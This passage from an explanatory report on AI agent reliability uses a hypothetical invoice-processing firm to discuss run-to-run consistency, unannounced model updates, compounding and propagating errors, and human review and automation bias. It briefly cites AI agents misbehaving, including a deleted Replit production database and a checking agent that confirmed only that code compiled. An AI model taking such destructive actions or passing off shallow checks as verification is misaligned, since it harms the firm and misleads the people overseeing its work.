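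Even among the newest models, the more capable one can be less consistent. On the programming tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4 per cent. Yet GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. A programmer who can test several attempts might prefer Claude Opus 5.5, but someone who cannot check the results might do better with GPT-6 Astra.

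An agent's consistency also depends on the kind of decision it is making. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, sorts its tasks into groups that include "go" and "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on the "go" tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 on the "stop" tasks. An invoice agent could likewise be dependable at posting ordinary invoices but erratic about when to hold one back, and a test made up mostly of ordinary invoices would not reveal this.

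A high consistency score may mean only that a model gives every case the same answer, as an invoice agent would if it escalated everything. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5 per cent of research submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, compared with 57.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra's grades agreed perfectly on some of the later criteria partly because it had passed none of the submissions on the earlier ones.

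### When the provider changes the model

The firm's tests apply only to the version of the agent it tested, and the firm usually does not control the model inside it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that a provider can change a model's parameters, its safety policies or the servers that run it while customers keep calling it at the same address. The firm's instructions and tools stay the same, and no error message appears.

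Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three faults in August 2025. One sent up to 16 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, without any change to the interface customers used. This is strong evidence that a model's behaviour can change unannounced, because Anthropic itself investigated and confirmed it.

Evidence from outside is harder to interpret. In a small trial, Chishti and colleagues asked several Claude models to write code. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all tests one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign that the model had been changed without notice. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and a model whose output varies from run to run can fail on the second day without any update.

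*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a larger shift in a dated version of GPT-4o, which customers would expect to stay fixed. A measure of how strongly the model influenced another agent's preferences averaged 1.18 over eight repetitions in May 2026, but was exactly zero in all eight in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. Chance is very unlikely to explain the change, but a fault in the experiment could also produce eight exact zeros.

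Even an announced upgrade can make an agent worse at a particular job. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra completed 47 per cent of the car insurance runs, while the older GPT-5.4 completed 63 per cent. A provider cannot warn the firm about such a loss in release notes, because the provider does not know the firm's suppliers or its rule on pallet charges, so only the firm can check whether its agent still handles them correctly.

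A firm can keep the old invoices on which it tested its instructions and use them to test the agent again. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning such a set automatically whenever the model, the prompts, the documents or the way the software retrieves them changes substantially. Because the model can be updated without notice, the firm also has to run the test on a schedule, perhaps every night. Ordinary monitoring is not enough because, as *AI Assurance* (2026) notes, software that watches only for error messages and slow responses misses a model that has become slightly wrong across many cases.

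*RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure of change, the share of cases in which the old and new versions produce different types of outcome. For invoices, the types might be "post" and "escalate". The measure would miss a new version that posts the same invoices under the wrong ledger codes, so the firm should compare the codes and amounts too.

The firm also needs to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Suppose it runs 500 test invoices twice on the same version and counts the invoices that succeed in one run and fail in the other. The erratic agent from the earlier table would differ on about 90 of them, and the steady agent on none. A single changed result from the steady agent is worth investigating, but a modest change in the erratic agent could go unnoticed among the usual 90. The firm must store results from several runs in advance, because after an unannounced update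 it may have no way to run the old version again.

Some changes will be improvements, so the firm has to decide beforehand which results it will accept. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting a minimum for each measure before the runs and not merging the measures into one score. In a single score, a gain in reading invoices could hide a loss in detecting duplicates. The minimum should also depend on how closely people supervise the work. According to Princeton's *Key Findings*, 90 per cent success with unpredictable failures is unacceptable for automation, although moderate reliability may be enough for a tool whose output somebody reviews.

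*Recursive Governance* (2026) goes further and proposes suspending an agent as soon as the provider releases a new version, until the agent passes its tests again. That is safe but expensive for a firm that processes about 450 invoices every working day. If the provider keeps the old version available, the firm can keep using it while testing the new one. If the old version is no longer available and the new one fails, the firm needs a second model that it has already tested, or enough clerks to process the invoices.

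## How errors build up and spread

If the agent misreads an order number in step 1, it fetches the wrong order in step 2 and compares the wrong figures in step 3. If it saves the wrong account number for a supplier, that supplier's later invoices go unpaid as well. The harm from a small mistake therefore depends on how many later steps and tasks it affects before a person or an automated check stops it.

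### Six steps in a row

Suppose each step of a run succeeds with probability q, whatever happens in the other steps. The chance that two steps both succeed is q × q, and the chance that all n succeed is q^n. With six steps at 99.5 per cent each, that is 0.995^6, or 97.0 per cent. At the invented firm, about 296 of the 10,000 monthly invoices would contain an error.

| Success per step | Six steps | Thirty steps |
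|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94.1% | 74.0% |
| 99.5% | 97.0% | 86.0% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 97.0% |

An agent that has to search for a missing order number may well need thirty steps. To finish without an error as often as an agent that needs only six, it must have about one-fifth the error rate at each step.

The formula underestimates the chance of a correct result if the agent repairs some of its mistakes. When it requests an order using a misread number, the accounting program may return an error message, and the agent can open the invoice again. If the agent repairs a share c of its errors, the chance of a correct result rises to (1 − (1 − q)(1 − c))^n. Repairing half of them would raise the firm's share of correct results from 97.0 to 98.5 per cent. The formula may also be too low because errors fall on the same invoices at each step. If the same 50 badly scanned invoices account for every error,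 the other 99.5 per cent are processed correctly.

An estimate of the share of flawless runs that assumes constant accuracy is too high if accuracy drops during the run, for example because the prompt grows with every tool result and the model overlooks more of it. A firm that tests each step separately, on short and correct inputs, won't notice this drop. An early error can also make later ones more likely. That does not change the share of flawless runs, because a run with one error is already flawed, but it makes a repair less likely and can turn one wrong field into several.

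### Mistakes that invite more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how long language models can keep repeating an easy step. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so a wrong total meant the model had failed to carry out a simple instruction.

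All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Accuracy per turn evidently fell, because at a steady 99 per cent per turn, 86 per cent of the attempts would still have been correct at that point.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since after a column of wrong sums another wrong sum may be quite likely.

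Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They did not refer to their earlier answers when working out the new one. Deleting the earlier turns also helped the models that answer directly, but telling them to check their own work helped only partly.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one go. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

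These models date from 2025 or earlier, and adding up numbers is very different from office work. Real tools return messages that may alert the agent to a mistake, and the experiment gave no credit for repairs. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning on more realistic benchmarks, including GAIA, but it may affect agents much less if they reason before each action.

The firm can take a cheap precaution anyway by using a fresh prompt for each invoice. If it put 50 invoices through one long conversation to save on fees, a wrong decision about a pallet charge on the third invoice would stay in the prompt for the remaining 47.

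### What long tasks reveal about short ones

METR, the organisation whose estimates Anthropic cited for Claude Opus 4.5, times skilled people on software tasks and records how often agents complete the same tasks. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

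Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's data. In his model, task length is measured by how long a human would take, and an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. This is the q^n formula with minutes instead of steps, so doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

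The model also fixes the ratio of the two horizons. If q is the chance of getting through one minute, the 80 per cent horizon is ln 0.8 / ln q minutes and the 50 per cent horizon is ln 0.5 / ln q minutes. The 80 per cent horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon for every agent, because q cancels. Similarly, three stretches of work that each have an 80 per cent chance of success have a combined chance of about 51 per cent.

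METR's measurements show a larger gap than Ord's model predicts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the horizons, reports 80 per cent horizons that are four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent ones, a ratio of 0.17 to 0.25. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, fits this pattern. Its 50 per cent horizon was at least 16 hours, though METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives a second-hand figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for the 80 per cent horizon, which makes the ratio at most 0.19. Ord's model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of more than five hours.

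Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts Gus Hamilton's analysis that the failure rate falls as a task continues. Hamilton added a second parameter, k, so that an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of T completes a task of length t with probability 0.5 raised to the power (t/T)^k. The failure rate is constant if k = 1 and falls over time if k is smaller. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6.

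For an agent with a horizon of 16 hours, the two versions give very different predictions about short tasks:

| | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 80% success | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 25 min |
| Task length at 99% success | 14 min | 50 s |
| Success on a five-minute task | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| Failures in 10,000 such tasks | 36 | 291 |

An invoice might take a clerk five minutes, so this difference could determine whether the firm can use the agent. The available data are not enough to show which estimate is right. Ord points out that a third curve, which METR uses, fits about as well as Hamilton's but gives a 99 per cent horizon 20 times as long. He concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

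Even the claim that the failure rate falls as a task goes on is disputed. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and each kind has its own constant failure rate. Nearly all the long tasks that an agent completes will be easy ones, so the failure rate will appear to fall with task length even though it is constant within each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curve alone cannot distinguish this effect from a real fall within tasks, and proposes using repeated runs instead.

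If an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task, it should succeed on two runs of a 30-minute task as often as on one run of an equally hard 60-minute task, because both give it the same number of chances to fail. In METR's older data, five leading models succeeded on two 30-minute runs more often than on one 60-minute run. If Zhao's assumptions hold, this is evidence against a constant or falling failure rate. It could mean that the rate rises during a task, or that human working time is only a loose measure of difficulty. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

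METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that tasks of the same length can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If invoices follow the same pattern, the firm would learn more from finding out which ones the agent always gets wrong than from any estimate of task length.

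Time horizons have kept growing. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November, with longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on other press reports, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models remained weaker on tasks that called for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

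Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than benchmarks because real work is messier. His argument concerns research tasks, but office procedures with unwritten rules are messy too.

### Documents that pass through many edits

An error lasts longer if the agent writes it into a file that later runs use. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how such errors accumulate. The three Microsoft researchers built DELEGATE-52, a benchmark with 310 work environments in 52 fields, from accounting to crystallography. Each environment contains a real document, five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks do not require.

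Grading long edits usually requires an expert to write the correct result for each one. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using only edits that a second instruction can reverse. In one example, the model splits the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges the files in date order in a new session. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Programs written for each field compare the two versions by content, so changing 200 grams of butter in a recipe to 800 lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not.

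Each test consists of ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The researchers tested 19 models. The next table shows how closely the documents still matched the originals, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
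| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |

The best three models lost about 25 per cent on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50 per cent. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits but nearly 16 points apart after 20, so a short test would not have predicted the ranking. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved almost everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' threshold of 98 points in only 11 of the 52 fields.

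The losses build up more slowly than the q^n pattern implies. If GPT-5.4 had kept 94.3 per cent of the content in every round trip, its score after ten would have been 56 instead of 71.5. In a longer test with 100 edits, the decline slowed further but did not stop, and GPT-5.4 ended just below 60. One possible reason is the mixture effect that Zhao describes. Documents that are easy to edit may stay intact while difficult ones lose most of their content early.

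The damage also occurs abruptly, which the average does not show. Most round trips left the document almost unchanged, but a few lowered its score by 10 to 30 points or more at once. These sudden losses account for about 80 per cent of the total. By the twentieth edit, 38 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's tests had included at least one such loss. A person who looked at three or four good edits could easily conclude that the model was safe.

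Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading models mostly altered it. A program can detect a deleted ledger line fairly easily by counting the lines before and after, but this check misses an altered amount because the count stays the same.

Scores were lower with larger files. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 with documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 with documents of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files raised the final scores of the four models tested this way by about 3 to 8 points.

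Giving four OpenAI models tools for reading and writing files and running code did not help either, and their final scores fell by 6 points on average. GPT-5.4 lost only 3 points. It used code for 45 per cent of its edits, compared with 10 per cent for the older GPT-4.1, which mostly rewrote whole files. The tools were simple, and a better set might well have changed the result.

DELEGATE-52 is weak evidence about short transactions with checks. In the benchmark, a model rewrites a document 20 times, with no check between edits and no person who could stop the process after a bad one. The invoice agent adds one entry to the ledger through a tool with defined fields, and the accounting program does not change the other entries. A program compares the amount with the purchase order before payment, and the next run starts from a new invoice.

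Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which the researchers published in May 2026 after their paper had attracted attention, also calls the benchmark a stress test and says that production systems can reduce such losses with verification and tools made for a particular field. That seems likely, but the post contains no measurements of such a system, and Microsoft sells AI products for office work. Models newer than those tested would probably also lose less, since GPT-4o scored 14.7 and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5.

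The benchmark is more relevant to files that the firm's agent maintains as text. Suppose the agent keeps a list of suppliers and their special terms, and rewrites the whole list whenever an entry changes. It could delete the note about the box supplier's refundable pallets while updating a different supplier's entry. A tool that changes only one field of one record removes most of this risk.

### From one case to the next

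METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because no problem depends on the others. The firm's invoices are also independent as long as each run starts afresh and takes its facts from sources that the agent has not changed. Errors on 10,000 invoices then add up, but one does not cause another. If one run stores something that another run uses, an error can spread from the first to the second.

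Suppose a firm less careful than the invented one lets its agent update supplier records. A printing company and a box supplier have similar names, and the agent saves the printer's account number in the box supplier's record. The number is valid, so it passes the format check. The box supplier's next invoice is genuine and matches its order, so the agent pays 4,180 euros to the printer. If the box supplier sends one such invoice a week and complains after three weeks, 12,540 euros will have gone to the wrong company.

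Each of those three runs was correct given what the record contained. Someone who inspected only the latest run would find that the agent read the invoice properly, compared it with the order and paid the account on file. Investigators have to trace the error back to whatever changed the record, so they need a log of changes to supplier data as well as a log of payments.

Past decisions can spread in the same way. An agent that is unsure which ledger code to use may look up how the firm booked the supplier's last five invoices. If the agent wrongly booked the first pallet charge as freight, the second run finds one example of freight, the third finds two, and soon the history looks like settled policy. This resembles self-conditioning, but the mistakes are in the ledger, so using a fresh prompt for every invoice does not remove them. The firm can limit the search to bookings that a clerk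 has confirmed.

Retries create a different problem. If the connection fails before the bank's confirmation arrives, the harness cannot determine whether the bank has carried out the payment order. Giving up may leave the supplier unpaid, and resending the order may pay the supplier twice. The identifying key mentioned earlier makes the order idempotent, meaning it is safe to repeat.

With an agent, ordinary software rather than the model should derive the key from the supplier and the invoice number. If the model then requests the payment again after a timeout, both requests have the same key, even if the wording in the reference field is slightly different. A key generated for each request would make the second one look like a new payment. The duplicate detection described earlier does not replace this key, because it checks for a second invoice and here there is only one.

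Retries can also multiply. If the harness tries every failed call three times and the workflow engine starts every failed step three times, a single payment can lead to nine orders. Without idempotency keys, a brief network fault on the day of a large payment run could be very expensive.

### From agent to agent and from firm to firm

Some firms divide a process among several agents, so that one reads the invoice, another assigns the ledger code and a third prepares the payment. If the first agent reads the box supplier's invoice and notes "180 euros, probably a delivery charge", the second may pass on "delivery charge: 180 euros". The payment agent then has no sign that the description was uncertain, and it can check the original invoice only if the system supplies it.

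*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) classifies such failures in a scheme called MAST, based on a close reading of about 150 records of multi-agent runs. MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of the result. The breakdowns between agents include withholding information another agent needs and ignoring what another agent has supplied.

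In one of their examples of poor checking, the agent responsible for verifying a chess program checked that the code compiled but not that the game followed the rules of chess. The equivalent in an invoice process would be a checking agent that confirms only that every field is filled in. The classification helps an investigator explain a failed run, but it doesn't show how much an error grows as it passes from one agent to another.

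DELEGATE-52 gives a rough measure of how errors build up when work passes between agents, although Laban and colleagues did not design it as a test of several agents. Each edit took place in a new session, where the model received the document from the previous session but no record of how it had been produced. An agent that takes over another agent's work is in the same position. After 20 handovers, the documents processed by the best three models had lost between 19 and 29 points. Each test used the same model throughout, so a chain of different models might do better or worse.

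Adding a second agent to check the first one's work helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. If the checking agent receives the first agent's summary of an invoice instead of the invoice itself, it can find contradictions in the summary but can't tell whether the first agent misread the amount.

An error is harder to correct once it leaves the firm. Suppose the firm's purchasing agent orders 4,000 boxes instead of 400. The supplier's agent accepts the order, books time on a machine and buys cardboard from a mill. A salesperson who knew the customer might have phoned to ask about the unusual quantity. The firm can correct its own database in a minute, but by the time it notices the error, the supplier has already cut the cardboard.

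Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by who can intervene. Where one organisation runs all the agents, it can stop or change any of them. Where several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, each controls only its own agents. On the open internet, no central authority governs how agents interact. The box order belongs in the second setting if both firms use the same marketplace, which could require a person to confirm any order ten times larger than usual. If the two agents deal with each other by email, the firm placing the order needs to apply such a rule itself before the order is sent.

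### Stopping an error before it spreads

A check after each step can catch an error while it still affects only one field. In another illustrative calculation, if six such checks each caught nine errors in ten and the agent corrected them, the success rate in the formula above would rise from 97.0 to 99.7 per cent, and the number of wrong invoices would fall from 296 to about 30. The firm should place the most thorough checks just before steps that would make an error hard to contain, such as saving a supplier record, handing work to another agent or sending anything outside the firm.

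A workflow engine can save a checkpoint, which is a record of the completed steps and their results. If the connection fails during step 5, the run can resume at that step without repeating earlier ones, such as posting an invoice. But a checkpoint can also contain wrong results, so the results have to be checked before they are saved.

Some actions are easy to reverse. An accountant can cancel a wrong posting with an opposite entry, which leaves both visible in the ledger. The firm can delete a payment from the queue before it goes out. Payment is sensibly placed last of the six steps. If it falls due 30 days after the posting, the firm has a month to find a mistake while it is still easy to correct. An agent that pays every invoice immediately to earn a small discount gives up that month.

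Restoring a backup, the remedy for the deleted Replit database, is less useful here. Restoring yesterday's accounts would remove about 450 invoices, nearly all of them correct, and the bank would not return any money. The firm usually has to reverse each wrong entry and ask the recipient for repayment, so it needs to know which entries are wrong.

Reconciliation can supply that information only if the other record does not contain the same error. The table compares three errors from this section with three records the firm could use.

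| Error | Purchase order | Bank statement | Supplier's monthly statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retry pays 4,180 euros twice | Agrees with the invoice | Two payments, one in the ledger | Shows a credit of 4,180 euros |
| The payment goes to the printing company | Agrees with the invoice | Agrees with the ledger | Shows the invoice as unpaid |
| The agent orders 4,000 boxes instead of 400 | Agrees with the invoice | Agrees with the ledger | Agrees with the ledger |

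The wrong order passes every comparison because all later records are based on it. Only a record made before the order, such as the warehouse's request for 400 boxes, would reveal the mistake. As with the match against the purchase order, the agent should not supply both of the records being compared.

How often the firm reconciles matters as much as what it compares. Pallet charges appear on 3 per cent of invoices, so a wrong rule for booking them produces about 14 wrong bookings every working day. A comparison each evening would catch the error after about 14 wrong bookings, while one at the end of the month would catch it after about 300.

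Volume limits reduce the damage during that delay because they work even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. The payment caps described earlier limit the amount of money, but a firm can also limit the number of actions. For example, the accounting program could accept no more than five changes to supplier records a day, or stop the agent if it has posted twice the usual number of invoices by noon.

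The firm can also introduce new instructions gradually. If it applies them to 50 invoices on the first day and a clerk checks all 50 that evening, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one includes a pallet charge. The clerk would then probably notice a wrong rule after one or two bad bookings. Rarer mistakes could still be missed, so the firm would have to increase the number of invoices over several days and keep checking, which takes clerks' time.

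## Human review: which cases reach a person, and what the person catches

Review by a clerk is the hypothetical firm's most expensive check, so the firm has to decide which invoices she should look at. It also has to find out how many of the errors in them she notices, because a review that misses most errors costs as much as one that finds them.

### Where a person can step in

The firm can require a clerk to approve every payment. Alternatively, it can escalate only some invoices to her and let the agent finish the rest, have her check a random sample of invoices the agent has already posted, or have her watch monthly totals and open individual invoices only when a total looks wrong. The table compares these forms of review using illustrative numbers.

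| Form of review | Invoices she opens in a month | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every payment | 10,000 | Any error, before the money leaves | Rare errors among thousands of correct invoices |
| Escalation of selected cases | 1,000 | An unlisted charge, a missing order | An error on an invoice that looks normal |
| Sampling afterwards | 300 | A fault that affects many invoices | A single expensive mistake |
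| Watching totals | None at first | A wrong rule applied hundreds of times | Small errors, and errors that cancel out |

Suppose the firm usually spends 60,000 euros a month on freight. If the agent starts booking all the pallet deposits as freight, the monthly total rises to 114,000 euros, and the clerk can see the problem without opening an invoice. A misread delivery charge that costs the firm 162 euros would be too small to notice in that total.

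Sampling happens after posting, but a clerk who checks the sample before the payments fall due can still stop the wrong ones.

Only 2.78 per cent of the public n8n workflows had an explicit approval gate before an outside action. One likely reason is that approving every action uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the agent has handled an invoice wrongly, L the loss if it has, d the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and c the cost of the review. If nobody checks the invoice, the expected loss is p × L. If a clerk checks it, the error still gets through with probability p × (1 − d), and the firm also pays c. Review is worthwhile when p × L is greater than p × (1 − d) × L + c, which simplifies to:

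p × L × d > c

If an invoice error costs a firm 200 euros, a reviewer catches 70 per cent of errors, and the two minutes she spends on each invoice cost 2 euros, the threshold for review is 2 / (200 × 0.7), or about 1.4 per cent. The firm should send her any invoice with a higher chance of error.

The threshold depends heavily on the amount at stake. If a wrong payment to the box supplier would lose the firm the whole 4,180 euros, a review is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 0.07 per cent. If the worst mistake would cost 20 euros, the chance of error has to exceed 14 per cent. A firm that applies one cut-off to every invoice therefore reviews too many small ones and too few large ones.

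The formula leaves out the harm a reviewer can do. If the clerk wrongly changes one in 200 correct invoices, and each such change also costs 200 euros, a review costs about 1 euro more on average and the threshold rises to 2.1 per cent.

### Choosing which invoices to escalate

The agent gets 300 of the firm's 10,000 invoices wrong, or 3 per cent. That is above the threshold, so if the firm knew nothing about individual invoices, it should review them all. This would take 333 hours a month, roughly two full-time jobs.

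Now suppose the firm can flag 1,000 invoices that contain 180 of the 300 errors. Reviewing them takes 33 hours, and the clerk catches 126 errors. Of the 174 that remain, 54 are on invoices she reviewed and 120 are on invoices she never saw. The last column of the table shows the losses she prevents minus the cost of her time.

| | Hours | Errors caught | Errors left | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
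| Review all 10,000 | 333 | 210 | 90 | 22,000 euros |
| Review 1,000 flagged, with 180 errors | 33 | 126 | 174 | 23,200 euros |
| Review 1,000 flagged, with 30 errors | 33 | 21 | 279 | 2,200 euros |

Reviewing only the flagged invoices is slightly better here than reviewing all of them. The 9,000 unflagged invoices have an error rate of 1.3 per cent, just below the threshold, so checking them would cost a little more than it saved. If each error cost 300 euros, full review would be better.

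The third row shows what happens when the flags carry no information about which cases are wrong. Many firms would choose cases by the agent's stated confidence, which works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong. If an agent handles 97 per cent of invoices correctly and reports 97 per cent confidence on every one, its confidence matches its average accuracy but can't help a firm choose which invoices to review. In the Princeton study, recent models had improved mainly at estimating their average accuracy, and not consistently at telling their successes from their failures.

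The firm can also flag invoices regardless of how the agent rates its own work, for example when the supplier is new, the currency is foreign, a charge is not listed on the order, or two runs give different results. None of these flags catches every error. If the firm does not flag delivery charges below 200 euros, it will miss a pallet deposit below that amount that the agent books as freight.

### Estimating what got through

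A random sample shows how many errors the other checks have missed. If the true error rate is r, the chance that 300 random invoices contain no error is (1 − r)^300, which is about 5 per cent when r is 1 per cent. So if the clerk checks 300 invoices and finds nothing wrong, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so the firm would need a clean sample of about 3,000 invoices to lower it to 0.1 per cent.

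A rate just below 1 per cent still allows nearly 100 wrong invoices a month. The calculation also assumes that the clerk notices every error in the sample. If she catches only 70 per cent, a clean sample shows only that the rate is below about 1.4 per cent.

The firm should sample the unflagged invoices separately, because nobody otherwise checks them. With 120 errors in 9,000 invoices, a sample of 300 would contain about four, and the clerk would probably find three. The firm also has to add rare kinds of invoice on purpose, as in the tests on past invoices. If ten invoices a month are in Swiss francs, a random sample of 300 from all 10,000 will miss all ten in about three months out of four.

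### A support desk that learned from its operators

A firm can also learn from its reviewers which cases to automate. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the researchers' company, T-Tech, uses in customer support.

The team introduced the system in stages. Software first recorded what operators had on their screens and what they did next, and the team trained a small language model to predict these actions. The model then began suggesting actions. Routine navigation ran automatically, but an operator had to accept or correct each critical action, such as sending a message or closing a chat.

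The team used these decisions to train a second model, the critic, to estimate whether a critical action was correct. In the final stage, the system carries out an action only if the critic's score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise hands the session to an operator, who continues from the same screen. The team sets the threshold so that operators would accept a target share of the automated actions, for example 90 per cent. If quality signals worsen for one type of request, the system goes back to making suggestions for that type.

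In a seven-day trial with about 15,500 customers in each group, operators working with the system spent 139 seconds of active time per customer, 39 per cent less than the 227 seconds spent by staff working without automation. The system completed 45 per cent of sessions without an operator. Other operators graded the outcomes without knowing which group they came from, and the difference in quality was not statistically significant.

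This is good evidence that selective automation saves time, because it comes from a controlled trial with real customers. The evidence on quality is weaker because the trial may have missed a small difference. The 45 per cent also includes sessions in which the customer did not reply before a time limit, and some of those customers may have given up. It is also unclear how far the system acts alone. Borovkov and colleagues describe the system as carrying out critical actions, which include messages, automatically, but they write in their ethics statement that a person must approve messages to customers.

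Their data also show that human feedback can be noisy. Operators accepted 92 per cent of suggested transfers but only 51 per cent of suggested messages. Of the 9,370 rejected suggestions the team analysed, 37.2 per cent involved operators' preferences or optional steps, so a rejection did not always mean the model was wrong.

The opposite mistake, where operators accept wrong suggestions without reading them, may be more dangerous. It trains the critic to approve the same errors, and the company then stops having operators review those cases.

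### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research on two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A clerk makes an error of commission if she approves a pallet deposit as freight because the agent suggested it, and an error of omission if she never opens the invoice because the agent did not flag it.

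A clerk who misses an error might have made the same mistake alone, so a missed error is not always evidence of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, cites a stricter measure that counts only cases where a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to invoice checking. The researchers asked 2,784 people in the United States to check carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled these suggestions and varied the quality of the first three, whether participants had to correct the figures they rejected, and whether good work earned a bonus.

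Participants accepted more wrong figures when rejecting one meant extra work. This applies directly to approval screens. If a clerk can accept an invoice with one click but has to type a reason and the right amount to reject it, she will probably reject too few. Participants' attitude to AI predicted their performance better than age or other demographic factors, and sceptics caught more errors. Bonuses had no consistent effect.

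Beck and colleagues recruited online workers, who had little reason to care about the figures. An experienced clerk may catch more than they did. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, and when other studies did find a bias in experts, it was mostly weaker. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that participants from West Point, the US military academy, had about 60 per cent lower odds than members of the public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of the bias also varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

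Expertise may not help much when errors are very rare. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a blog post, recounts two classic experiments. In the late 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for occasional irregular movements, and they began missing more of them within the first half hour. In a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, people with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events the aid failed to report, while people without it missed 3 per cent. Neither task closely resembles office work, but a clerk checking a queue of nearly perfect invoices is in a similar position.

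As the agent improves, the reviewer has to read more invoices to come across each error. At an error rate of 3 per cent, she comes across a wrong invoice about once an hour. At 0.1 per cent, she would have to read 1,000 invoices over 33 hours to come across one, at a cost of 2,000 euros. The firm would then do better to review only large payments and a small sample.

### What people approve when an agent asks

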